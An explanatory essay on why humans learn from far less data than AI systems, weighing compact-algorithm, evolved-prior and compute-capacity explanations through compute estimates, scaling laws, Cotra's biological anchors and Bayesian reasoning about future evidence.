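# Why Brains Learn from Little Data: Telling a Compact Algorithm from a Costly Evolved Prior

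## Two explanations of why brains learn from little data

Sample efficiency describes how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. People are much more sample-efficient than most AI systems, and researchers disagree about why. The disagreement matters outside neuroscience because the explanations imply very different amounts of computing hardware for a machine as capable as a person, which affects who could build one.

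A person can become competitive at the video game StarCraft II in well under a year of play. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the game's Grandmaster rank, learned to imitate 971,000 human games (about 18 years of play) and then played copies of itself for roughly another 13,300 years of game time. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (Samuel Knoche, 2026) estimates the larger figure from AlphaStar's published training speeds, so it is approximate, but no plausible correction would bring it near one year.

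Some writers treat sample efficiency as very close to intelligence. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, offers as one definition of intelligence the amount of data a learner must see in a domain before it can work there competently. Compute efficiency instead measures how few arithmetic operations a learner needs to reach a given skill. These are usually counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.) A program that goes over the same small dataset ten thousand times may be very sample-efficient but waste a lot of compute. Government restrictions on access to chips limit compute, so evidence that brains need little data does not by itself show that such restrictions would fail.

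A prior is whatever a learner assumes or has built in before it sees the data. The StarCraft novice already knows how to see, plan and use a mouse, and all of that belongs to her prior for the game. She learned much of it in childhood, but the dispute here concerns the part she had at birth. Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest importance to AI far beyond human ability. It can be fast or slow and can involve one small group or the whole industry.

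### The compact-algorithm account

According to the compact-algorithm explanation, the brain learns from little data because it runs a fairly simple general learning algorithm, which would need little computation once someone discovered it. The boldest version is in Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) lack this algorithm and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

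Byrnes's existence proof is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he takes it to be a more or less uniform learner that starts from random settings. If so, its connections initially hold nothing about grammar, faces or tools, and one procedure learns them all. Cortical uniformity is contested, but he also has an argument that doesn't depend on it. Whatever algorithm the whole brain runs, its specification has to fit in the genome, which is small. Not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and people. And humans, with no further change to their design, went on to develop farming, science and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

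The last of these arguments is the strongest. Selection cannot have tuned anybody for rocketry, so the skill must come from general learning. This is a problem for the theory that people inherit a large stock of task-specific skills, but not for the theory that they inherit a finely tuned general learner. The short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans doesn't settle much either, since it shows only that the last step took little evolution and leaves open how much it took to produce the chimpanzee's brain.

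Byrnes's picture leads him to expect a sharp, local takeoff after very little further research. He also thinks that once the algorithm is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train superintelligent systems from scratch.

### What the gaming-GPU estimate rests on

Those conclusions rest on a guess that human-level AI will need something like one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics processor sold for home computers), both for training and for running at human speed. Byrnes does not defend the guess in that essay, but his earlier *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives the grounds for it. That essay estimates how much computation the brain performs and treats the result as an upper limit.

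Byrnes starts from about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons, each passing between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. He takes his method from Joseph Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power, which allowed up to 10¹⁵ signals a second and between 1 and 100 FLOP for each. Byrnes settles on 1 FLOP per signal. He then argues for reducing the estimate further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because engineers who understood the algorithm would write it directly for silicon instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the size of this reduction, but because of it he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, the leading gaming card of the time, performs 8.3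 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The memory estimate is less certain. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of incompressible information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the gaming PC. In June 2024 he raised the ceiling to about 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, after a reader reminded him of memory savants such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He still put the odds at 75% that one 2023 gaming PC is enough to run a system with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, after a few years of work on making the algorithm efficient.

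Raising a newborn to a competent twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the computation of one year of the engineer's work, whereas the corresponding ratio for LLMs, on an estimate Byrnes cites, may be several hundred million. If the human ratio applies, anyone who can run such a system can also train one. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a single card running at human speed twenty years. *Foom & Doom 1* gives a lower figure, a thousandth of the computation developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Google's PaLM, a large 2022 model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousandth of that would occupy one RTX 4090 for just under a year. The 2025 claim therefore needs the brain-based figure to shrink by another factor of about 25, and so depends on the discount Byrnes left unjustified.

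Explaining away the StarCraft comparison would not refute the hardware claim. In a reply to Knoche, Byrnes says his main reason for expecting low compute is the estimate of how much the brain computes, not sample efficiency. But this estimate covers only the compute for one upbringing, given a learner with the right design. It leaves out the compute needed to find that design, which is the subject of the opposing account.

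### The costly-prior account

According to the evolved-prior explanation, brains learn from little data because evolution has already done an enormous search over the brain's initial structure and drives. Selection adjusted the types of neuron, the wiring between regions, the rules by which connections change, and the things an infant finds rewarding. Every newborn inherits the result without repeating the search. An engineer who starts from nothing has to find an equivalent.

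*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman's comments on Ajeya Cotra's forecasting report, describes two levels of training. The inner level is what an organism learns while it matures, or what a neural network learns in one training run. The outer level is the search over designs, which evolution or AI researchers perform. A single step of the outer search can require many complete runs of the inner level, so the inner level may appear to need few resources even when the total is enormous.

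The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone holds a version that emphasizes drives. He suggests that the genome encodes a rich set of reward signals, including hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity, and that these signals make a lifetime of experience far more instructive. Knoche accepts part of this. He thinks human drives are the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, with each organism's life as one trial, and that developers who want comparable machinery would need to replace that selection with hand design or a search of their own.

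Curiosity is an encouraging example of an inherited drive that programmers can reproduce without rerunning evolution. They gave game-playing agents a hand-written reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and one of those agents, Agent57, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a well-known Atari suite. These included Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that earlier agents hardly progressed. Knoche thinks that such compact drives may be rediscoverable, while the more idiosyncratic ones will take some effort to relearn. Byrnes goes further in his 2023 post, rejecting the idea that evolution put vast amounts of fine-tuned machinery into the brain. He grants that the network's architecture and settings are tuned to some extent, but expects that a small team of programmers could reproduce that tuning by trial and error. Both sides believe in inherited structure, but they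 disagree about how hard it would be to find again.

### What the size of the genome limits

People often cite the genome's small size as if it settled this debate. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome contains at most about 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. The true figure for the brain is lower, because much of the sequence is repetitive and only part of it is relevant to the brain.

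Against the roughly 150 trillion synapses that Knoche cites for a human brain, 6.4 billion bits is one bit for every 23,000 synapses or so. The genome therefore cannot contain anything like a list of connection strengths. Whoever imagines that a baby arrives with the equivalent of a trained network's weights has to give the idea up. A large prior, meaning one that takes many bits to write down, has a hard limit here. (Development can unfold a short description into an elaborate brain, as a short program can draw an elaborate picture, but the information in the picture is still no more than the information in the program.)

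Byrnes is right that the brain's algorithm has to fit in the genome, but this limit is looser than it sounds. If only a tenth of the genome bears on the brain, that still leaves 80 megabytes, equivalent to more than a million lines of computer code. An algorithm with a million lines of peculiar, interdependent detail would fit in the genome but would not be compact.

More importantly, a prior's length tells us little about how hard it was to find. Imagine a lock that opens only to one string of 100 bits and gives no hint when a guess is close. The string takes 13 bytes to write down, but finding it could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, or about 10³⁰. Natural selection doesn't search blindly like this, because partly right designs leave more offspring, so the amount of search needed to find a good brain design depends on how many useful intermediate stages exist. The 800-megabyte figure limits the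 prior's length but not the difficulty of finding it, so a defender of the costly-prior account can accept the arithmetic.

Byrnes also believes that the algorithm is short but hard to find. When critics ask why nobody has found his simple core, he answers that plenty of elegant things took a long time to find, and cites the still unsolved Riemann Hypothesis and the decades of confusion before Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. He differs in thinking that human understanding can reach the algorithm with few resources, since researchers have working brains to study.

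### The capacity account

Knoche proposes a third explanation, the capacity account, in which the brain needs little data because it is very large and computes a great deal for each experience. He attributes part of the gap to what people learn before the task begins and part to evolved drives, but argues that most of the remaining mechanisms achieve sample efficiency through computation.

The argument from size uses a regularity in how language models improve. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the 2022 work known as Chinchilla, fitted a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its number of training tokens D (the word fragments it reads):

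L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is error that no model can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. A bigger N shrinks the middle term, so the model can reach the same L with less data. AI developers split a compute budget between N and D. Biology was limited instead by the length of a life, and the brain ended up with enormous capacity and little data. Knoche compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of the largest current models. That makes the brain about fifteen times bigger if one synapse counts as one parameter, an equivalence he calls very uncertain.

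The formula also shows how little size can do alone. If a model's developers have split their compute between size and data in the best way, increasing N without limit while holding the error fixed cuts the data requirement by at most a factor of between eight and nine, given Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents (0.34 for size, 0.28 for data). A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions of tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Size would matter far more for a model that is much too small for its data, and Knoche's best example is the self-driving car. A Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, room for about 32 billion parameters, which is thousands of times fewer than a driver has synapses.

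So this explanation has to rely mostly on computation per experience. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, learns a model of how its game behaves, tries out moves inside that model, and reanalyses old games as it improves. It does many hours' worth of calculation for each hour of real play. On a benchmark that allows two hours of play per Atari game, its average score is above the human one, though people still beat it on 11 of the 26 games. If brains work in a similar way, engineers could match their data efficiency and still need a huge amount of compute. Knoche accepts that the core of intelligence may be simple and that a few hundred lines of code might be enough to train a human-level system. But he estimates that training would take at least 1,000 times the compute of the best consumer GPU, and concludes that limits on training compute would still work. He is much less sure about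 limits on running a finished model.

Byrnes concedes that the story is coherent but rejects it. He says that cortical circuits look nothing like the layers of an LLM, and that a person replaying a memory has stopped attending to the world, so replay replaces fresh experience instead of adding to it. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that brains are extremely oversized networks with an unusually aggressive training regime, and that this combination reduces both the data and the computation needed. The hypothesis has not been demonstrated at scale, but it means that evidence for large capacity would not automatically be evidence for large compute.

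### Cotra's attempt to put a price on each

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that tried to forecast transformative AI, by which she meant AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used biology to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarised the resulting "anchors" in 2022:

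| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network (short, medium, long tasks) | Training a brain-sized network by known scaling laws | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴, 10³⁷ | 15%, 30%, 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

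She gave the remaining 10% of her probability to the possibility that every anchor is too low. The lifetime anchor is roughly the computation needed if the compact-algorithm account is true, and the evolution anchor is roughly the computation needed if the costly-prior account is true and engineers can find no shortcut. The two anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude.

The lifetime figure can be reconstructed from Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). Carlsmith's median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) gives 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cotra priced at about $10 million in 2019. She multiplied the FLOP figure by 1,000 because human artefacts usually fall short of their natural counterparts. She then removed the cheapest scenarios, since companies could already have afforded them and would have succeeded. These adjustments raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

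Byrnes objects to both adjustments. He argues that companies cannot run an algorithm nobody has discovered, no matter how much money they have. He also argues that Carlsmith had already converted neurons into silicon-chip operations, so a penalty for human clumsiness double-counts. The first objection is sound if one accepts that such an algorithm exists, which Cotra did not. The adjustments account for most of the difference between their estimates. Cotra's starting figure is only about sixteen times Byrnes's estimate of 6 × 10²² FLOP for an upbringing, but her final figure is more than 100,000 times his.

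Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation of the evolution estimate. Cotra supposed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, so together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second for a billion years. A billion years is 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is consistent with the reported 10⁴¹, given how rough the inputs are. The figure of 10⁴⁵ in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) does not follow from these inputs and looks like a mistake.

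Critics have called Cotra's evolution figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP both too high and too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* used the energy that animals could have consumed to estimate a ceiling of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's number. Commenters on Sempere's post pointed out that the anchor counts the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. That environment would be far more demanding to simulate than an Atari game, so it is unsafe to treat 10⁴¹ as an upper bound. The figure may still be far too high for a practical search, because engineers can use gradients (calculations of which small change would help), while natural selection worked only through births and deaths.

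In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described her quantitative estimates as "very much in flux", and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, that the method's value lay in setting bounds. Her median date for transformative AI, around 2050, now looks late. An Astral Codex Ten retrospective traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and later measurements put at 200%. It also finds that removing the extreme anchors and keeping only a middling neural-network one hardly changes the forecast. The report's forecasting record is therefore almost no guide to whether 10²⁴ or 10⁴¹ is the better estimate of the computation needed to produce a mind.

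## What each explanation predicts, and how to weigh an observation

The compact-algorithm, costly-prior and capacity accounts all fit the existing observations that people learn to drive in a few dozen hours, the genome holds at most 800 megabytes, and language models read trillions of words. Everyone who proposed one of the accounts already knew these facts, so they are weak evidence for any one account over the others. A new observation helps only if its probability differs between the accounts, and those probabilities are trustworthy only if someone wrote them down before looking.

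Byrnes and Knoche came close to doing this in an exchange about driving. Byrnes argued that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years on virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive a real car from thirty hours of practice. Knoche replied that he saw a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2, with over 1,000 times the memory of a Tesla's current computer, would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. If someone built that system, success would make it harder to believe that today's methods lack something essential, and failure would remove the best example for the capacity account.

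### Three signals and three accounts

People who follow this debate have proposed three signals to watch for. The table gives what each account predicts about them, and why.

| Signal | Compact-algorithm account | Costly-prior account | Capacity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small laboratory matches frontier learning with little data and compute | Fairly likely in the long run, because training is cheap for anyone who has the algorithm | Unlikely, because the search costs more than a small laboratory can pay, unless it copies a prior from a bigger model or from brain research | Very unlikely, because the laboratory could match the data only by spending more compute |
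| Neuroscientists find a simple learning rule in the cortex | Likely, and the rule should learn well from a random start on modest hardware | Possible, because evolution may have put its effort into wiring, settings and drives, in which case the rule alone should learn badly | Fairly likely, because a short program may be enough, but it should learn well only at enormous scale |
| Gains on data-efficiency benchmarks are steady or sudden | Sudden, because little works until someone finds the algorithm, and then data and compute both drop | Mostly steady, because researchers recover the prior piece by piece and pay for each piece | Steady, because gains follow the compute that entrants spend |

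Byrnes is the most specific about timing. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, making it far better than people at nearly everything will take no more than about 30 person-years of research and about two calendar years. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but very little more was needed to get it far beyond that. Before the first impressive result, he expects the new systems to be obscure, so his version predicts a long period with little sign of them on the benchmarks.

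All three accounts allow for a simple cortical learning rule, so finding one would hardly distinguish between them. Measuring how well the rule learns, and with how much hardware, would distinguish between them much better.

### The Bayes factor

The Bayes factor measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the first hypothesis's starting odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25) by the Bayes factor gives its updated odds, which can then be converted back into a probability.

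Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that someone gives the compact-algorithm account a prior probability of 20%. She thinks the probability that a small laboratory will match frontier learning within some fixed period is 0.5 if the account is true and 0.05 if it is false. If one succeeds, the Bayes factor is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5 and the probability to about 71%. If none succeeds in that period, the Bayes factor is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and the probability falls to about 12%.

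By her own numbers, the signal has only a 14% chance of appearing (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), so she will most likely end up a bit more sceptical than she began.

"False" here covers two rival accounts, and 0.05 is the average of their probabilities for the laboratory's success. Suppose each rival starts at 40%, and success has probability 0.08 under the costly-prior account, since a laboratory can sometimes copy a prior, and 0.02 under the capacity account. The compact-algorithm account still rises to 71%, but the costly-prior account falls to 23% and the capacity account to 6%, so the costly-prior account becomes the rival that deserves more attention.

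Suppose the probability of discovering a simple cortical rule is 0.9 under the compact-algorithm account and 0.6 otherwise. The discovery would then have a Bayes factor of 1.5, which moves the probability of the account from 20% to about 27%. Nearly six independent discoveries of this strength would be needed to equal one observation with a factor of 10. Establishing that there is no simple rule would shift the probability more, because its factor is 0.1 / 0.4, which lowers 20% to about 6%. But neuroscientists would have to search thoroughly enough to be confident that no such rule exists, and nobody is near that point.

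Deadlines matter for the same reason. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away, so one year without the small-laboratory signal is very weak evidence against his account. If the chance of seeing that signal in the next year is 5% on his account and 0.5% on the others, not seeing it lowers the probability of his account from 20% to about 19%.

### Whether data and compute fall together

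When a new learner needs less data than an old one, the most useful question is whether it also needs less compute. If both reach the same skill and the new one needs a tenth of the data, the compact-algorithm account predicts that its compute also fell, because a better algorithm wastes less of everything. The capacity account predicts that its compute rose, because the learner makes up for missing experience by doing more calculation on each piece of data it gets. Developers can count both data and compute, so they can check which prediction holds. The costly-prior account also predicts that the finished learner needs less of both, but only after a search that used a lot of resources.

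The trade is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied 12 simulated control tasks. They varied the updates-to-data ratio σ, the number of times the program adjusts its network for each new step of experience. For a fixed level of performance, the data needed, D, and the compute needed, C, followed

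D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

C(σ) ≈ 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D(σ)

Here N is the size of the network, B is the number of past experiences used in each update, and α, β and D_min are fitted constants. Raising σ reduces the data needed toward D_min, but never below it. If doubling σ cut the data by a quarter and left B unchanged, compute would rise by half. Plotting C against D gives a frontier, a curve on which using less of one resource requires using more of the other. Rybkin and colleagues could predict points on the curve that they had left out of the fit.

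A better algorithm would move the whole curve toward the origin, but so would better settings. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that, for each level of data efficiency, one combination of network size and σ uses the least compute. Choosing the two settings well together improved both data efficiency and compute efficiency, while raising only one of them required substantially more data. A laboratory that compares its new method with a badly tuned old one can therefore see data and compute fall together even if the new algorithm is no better.

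Both effects show up in language models. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, limited their models to 100 million tokens. The best earlier recipe reached a prediction error of 3.35 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOP, then got worse with more compute because the models overfitted, meaning that they learned accidents of the training text. Baron and colleagues adjusted the training settings to the scale of each run and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models (ensembling). They reached 3.27 nats with the same compute and under 3.20 with ten times as much. The first gain required no extra compute apart from the search for the settings, while the second was about the same size and required ten times the compute.

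*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with no limit on compute, ensembles, larger models and much heavier regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting) cut the data needed by a factor of 5.17. That is a large saving, but a leading model trains on over 100,000 times as many tokens as a child hears words.

The trade also has a ceiling. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on text that they repeated or paraphrased. They kept Hoffmann and colleagues' formula but changed the data term to

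B/(D + ηD′)^β

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the worth of each one compared with a fresh token. However large D′ became, ηD′ levelled off at some multiple R* of the original data. They fitted this ceiling as

R* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^τ

(τ here is the paper's σ, renamed to avoid confusion with the updates-to-data ratio.) For repetition, both exponents were near −0.4, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as the amount of text per parameter increases. With the paper's constants, a 600-million-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter can gain at most about four extra datasets' worth of value from repeating its text.

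The brain is far outside the fitted range. Its size lowers the ceiling, but its tiny supply of words per synapse raises it. Putting 150 trillion synapses and 100 million words into the formula gives an R* of about 30, which makes a childhood's words worth a few billion tokens at most. Leading LLMs train on thousands of times more. An extrapolation this long is unreliable, and children also learn from what they see and do. Still, it suggests that the capacity account can't rely on repetition alone and needs some richer use of compute, such as planning inside a learned model.

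So the published experiments mostly show a trade-off, plus modest gains from tuning that don't require one. These results barely favor the capacity account over the compact-algorithm account, with a Bayes factor close to 1, because the experiments all test known algorithms. The compact-algorithm account is about an algorithm that nobody has found, and its defenders would also expect known algorithms to behave this way. A stronger test would need a new kind of learner that reduces both quantities by more than tuning could explain.

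Byrnes in effect predicts that the compute needed will fall to a thousandth of what was used on LLMs in 2022, presumably with something like a human's data. The speed of that fall would matter as well as its size. If ordinary algorithmic progress triples compute efficiency every year, as later measurements suggest, it cuts the compute needed for a given skill a thousandfold in a little over six years. The same reduction in one year would be very hard to explain without a new algorithm.

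The comparison also has to be fair to the older methods. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) is a good example. It treats pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on synthetic data before it sees real text, and regularisation with ensembling as competing uses for compute once text has run out. The first adds a prior and the second does more computation per token, so the comparison is a small version of the dispute about brains. The experiments match compute across methods and, where text is scarce, search for the best model size separately for each method and budget.

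### What Byrnes's estimate of the brain can and can't separate

Results about data alone would hardly affect Byrnes's position, which rests mainly on the estimate that the brain computes at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. We can apply the same arithmetic to that estimate.

Suppose the brain does compute that little. This would be surprising under the capacity account but not under the costly-prior account, because an enormous search could still have produced a brain that needs little computation to run. As an illustration, give the finding a probability of 0.8 under both the compact-algorithm and costly-prior accounts and 0.2 under the capacity account. The compact-algorithm account then rises from 20% to 29%, the costly-prior account rises from 40% to 57%, and the capacity account falls from 40% to 14%. Byrnes's main argument is a good one against Knoche, but it can't distinguish his own view from the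 claim that the brain's design took an enormous search to find.

The estimate itself is also disputed. Carlsmith notes in his report, on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than that it is required. This helps Byrnes, who only needs to show that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough. But a commenter on his 2023 post objected that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only when they multiply dense grids of numbers. Because the brain's connections are sparse, the commenter put the requirement on such a card closer to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes would presumably answer that engineers who understood the algorithm would not copy the brain's wiring.

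*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* lists ways its estimate could be off by a factor of 1,000 or more. It considers the most likely to be that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and make up for it with brute force. AI would then be expensive even though a compact algorithm exists, so anyone judging policy needs separate probabilities for whether the algorithm exists and whether researchers will find it. The paper also acknowledges that its memory argument may be confused and that one should perhaps count synapses after all, which would mean 10 to 100 terabytes. Better measurements of how the brain stores information would help settle the memory question, but a record on a data-efficiency benchmark would not.

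### Where the weighing goes wrong

An account can survive any result if its defenders are allowed to add to it afterwards. If no laboratory finds the algorithm, a defender of the compact-algorithm account can say that it is hard to find. If a laboratory does, a defender of the costly-prior account can say that it borrowed its prior from the brain, and a defender of the capacity account can say that it must have used more compute than it admitted. Any of these replies might be true. Assigning probabilities in advance limits this freedom, because they must add up to 1. Someone who gives a laboratory a 0.5 chance of finding the algorithm also gives it a 0.5 chance of failing, and has to accept a loss of credibility if the result favors a rival account. Byrnes does commit himself to one prediction, that LLMs will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue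 with no human help, whatever improvements developers add. If one did, his claim that LLMs lack the core of intelligence would be in serious trouble.

Vague thresholds cause a similar problem, because people tend to decide what a claim like "a small laboratory matches frontier learning" means once they know the result. Qin and colleagues generated their paraphrases with a language model that had already been trained, and they left the compute for generating them out of their totals. That is reasonable for an engineering study, but it would be misleading as evidence about brains, since the paraphrasing model brought in knowledge from text outside the fixed dataset. Baron and colleagues' recipe reduces to two short formulas for the training settings, but they found those formulas by running grids of experiments at 110 combinations of data, model size and training length. Distillation, in which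 a small model learns to copy a large one or an ensemble, can make the compute used for learning even harder to see. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a student model an eighth of the ensemble's size kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling. A small finished model is therefore weak evidence that learning took little compute.

A usable threshold specifies the test, the score, the maximum amount of data, a date, and a limit on total compute. That total includes failed runs, tuning, and the training of any model whose output the laboratory used.

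Choosing the benchmark after seeing the results is just as bad. Suppose each of ten benchmarks has an independent 5% chance of a sudden jump if the compact-algorithm account is false, and a 50% chance if it is true. The chance of at least one jump is then 40% if the account is false, and almost 100% if it is true. The Bayes factor for "some benchmark jumped" is therefore about 2.5, which raises a prior probability of 20% to only 38%. A jump on a benchmark named in advance would have raised it to 71%.

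Correlation between signals is harder to notice. A laboratory might read about a cortical learning rule, build a system on it, match frontier models and set a benchmark record, all within a few months. Multiplying three Bayes factors of 10 would raise the probability of the compact-algorithm account from 20% to 99.6%. But the signals have a common cause, so each factor after the first should be conditional on the earlier signals. If each of the later two then has probability 0.9 under the compact-algorithm account and 0.8 otherwise, the combined factor is about 12.7, which raises the probability from 20% to 76%.

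A simple rule may still have been hard to find. Byrnes sets a high standard for the rule. He notes that there are dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, and that the simulations built on them are unimpressive toys. He argues that a correct and complete theory would give a simulation that could see, talk, reason and do science. A rule that met this standard would show that the algorithm is short but, as with the genome, would leave open how hard it was to find. By Byrnes's account, neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem without success, even while studying a working example that evolution provided. If the rule did turn out to be enough by itself, though, anyone could copy it from a published paper, however hard it had been to find.

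## Comparing human and machine learning on equal terms

Estimates of how much data machines need range from several hundred thousand times what a person needs to less than a tenth of it. The estimates differ mainly in what they count as data, so nobody can tell whether the gap has closed without settling that first. Doing so takes five decisions:

1. Name the skill, and the score at which both learners count as having it.
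2. Count everything each learner experienced before practice began.
3. Count every sense, in the same units as the machine's data.
4. State what each learner had built in before its first experience.
5. Decide whether replayed or imagined experience counts.

Comparisons between human and machine drivers depend heavily on how much of the human's earlier experience is counted. A teenager practises for about 30 hours, while Tesla's customers, according to Knoche, have driven some 10 billion miles with the company's driver-assistance software. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or eleven million times the teenager's practice. But by seventeen she has also spent around 80,000 hours awake, and counting all of them reduces the ratio to about 4,000. That is too many hours, since most of a childhood has nothing to do with roads, but 30 is far too few for someone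 who can already judge distances and guess what a pedestrian will do next. The choice of which hours to count therefore changes the ratio by more than three orders of magnitude, regardless of how well either learner learns.

### Words, tokens and bits

For language, the 100 million words a child hears by age twelve are usually compared with the tokens in a training corpus. Knoche puts the corpora of leading open models at 1.5 to 4 × 10¹³ tokens, which is 150,000 to 400,000 times the child's total, or more than five orders of magnitude. Converting the child's words to tokens, at about 1.3 tokens a word, only lowers the ratio to between 115,000 and 300,000. Knoche calls the difference roughly four orders, which would be right for a corpus of a trillion words. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives that size as the bottom of the range for modern models.

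The estimate for children is also uncertain. Recordings of children under four suggest that they hear a few million adult words a year, or tens of millions by age twelve. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on child-sized corpora, rounded this up to 100 million. If 30 million is closer, the gap exceeds a factor of a million at the top of the range.

These ratios also compare learners with different skills. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues point out in *Bigger is not always better* (2025) that mainstream corpora include text in dozens of languages, and that computer code made up 17% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. In the first BabyLM contest, which Wilcox and colleagues ran, the best models came within a few percentage points of people at judging whether English sentences are grammatical, after training on 100 million words or fewer. For that skill,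 the gap in words has nearly closed. It is much harder to say how many words a model would need to know what a twelve-year-old knows and nothing else.

Wilcox and colleagues note that models and children each have advantages. A model receives text already divided into words, while a child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. The child can talk to other people, while a model in pretraining only observes. They think the word divisions help too little to spoil a comparison about grammar, but that the quantity of text could spoil one. At a minimum, they want a model to see no more examples of a construction than a child typically hears.

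A child also sees and touches things while she listens. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child takes in 1.15 petabytes of visual data by the age of four, 57 times the 20 terabytes in a corpus of 10¹³ tokens. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second each and by 16,000 waking hours. Knoche corrects the inputs. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas, which Koch and colleagues published in 2006, imply that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second down a million fibres, or 10 bits a second per fibre instead of LeCun's 10 bytes. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, so Knoche multiplies one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2.

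| To age twelve | LeCun's inputs | Knoche's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual data per second | 1.6 × 10⁸ bits | 1.2 × 10⁷ bits |
| Total over 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits (4 petabytes) | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits (300 terabytes) |
| Ratio to 4 × 10¹³ tokens as stored (16 bits each) | 50 | 4 |
| Ratio to the same tokens as information (about 4 bits each) | 200 | 15 |

The correction cuts the total by a factor of 13, but a sighted child still receives more raw information than the largest open text corpora contain, despite encountering about 100,000 times fewer words than a language model does in training.

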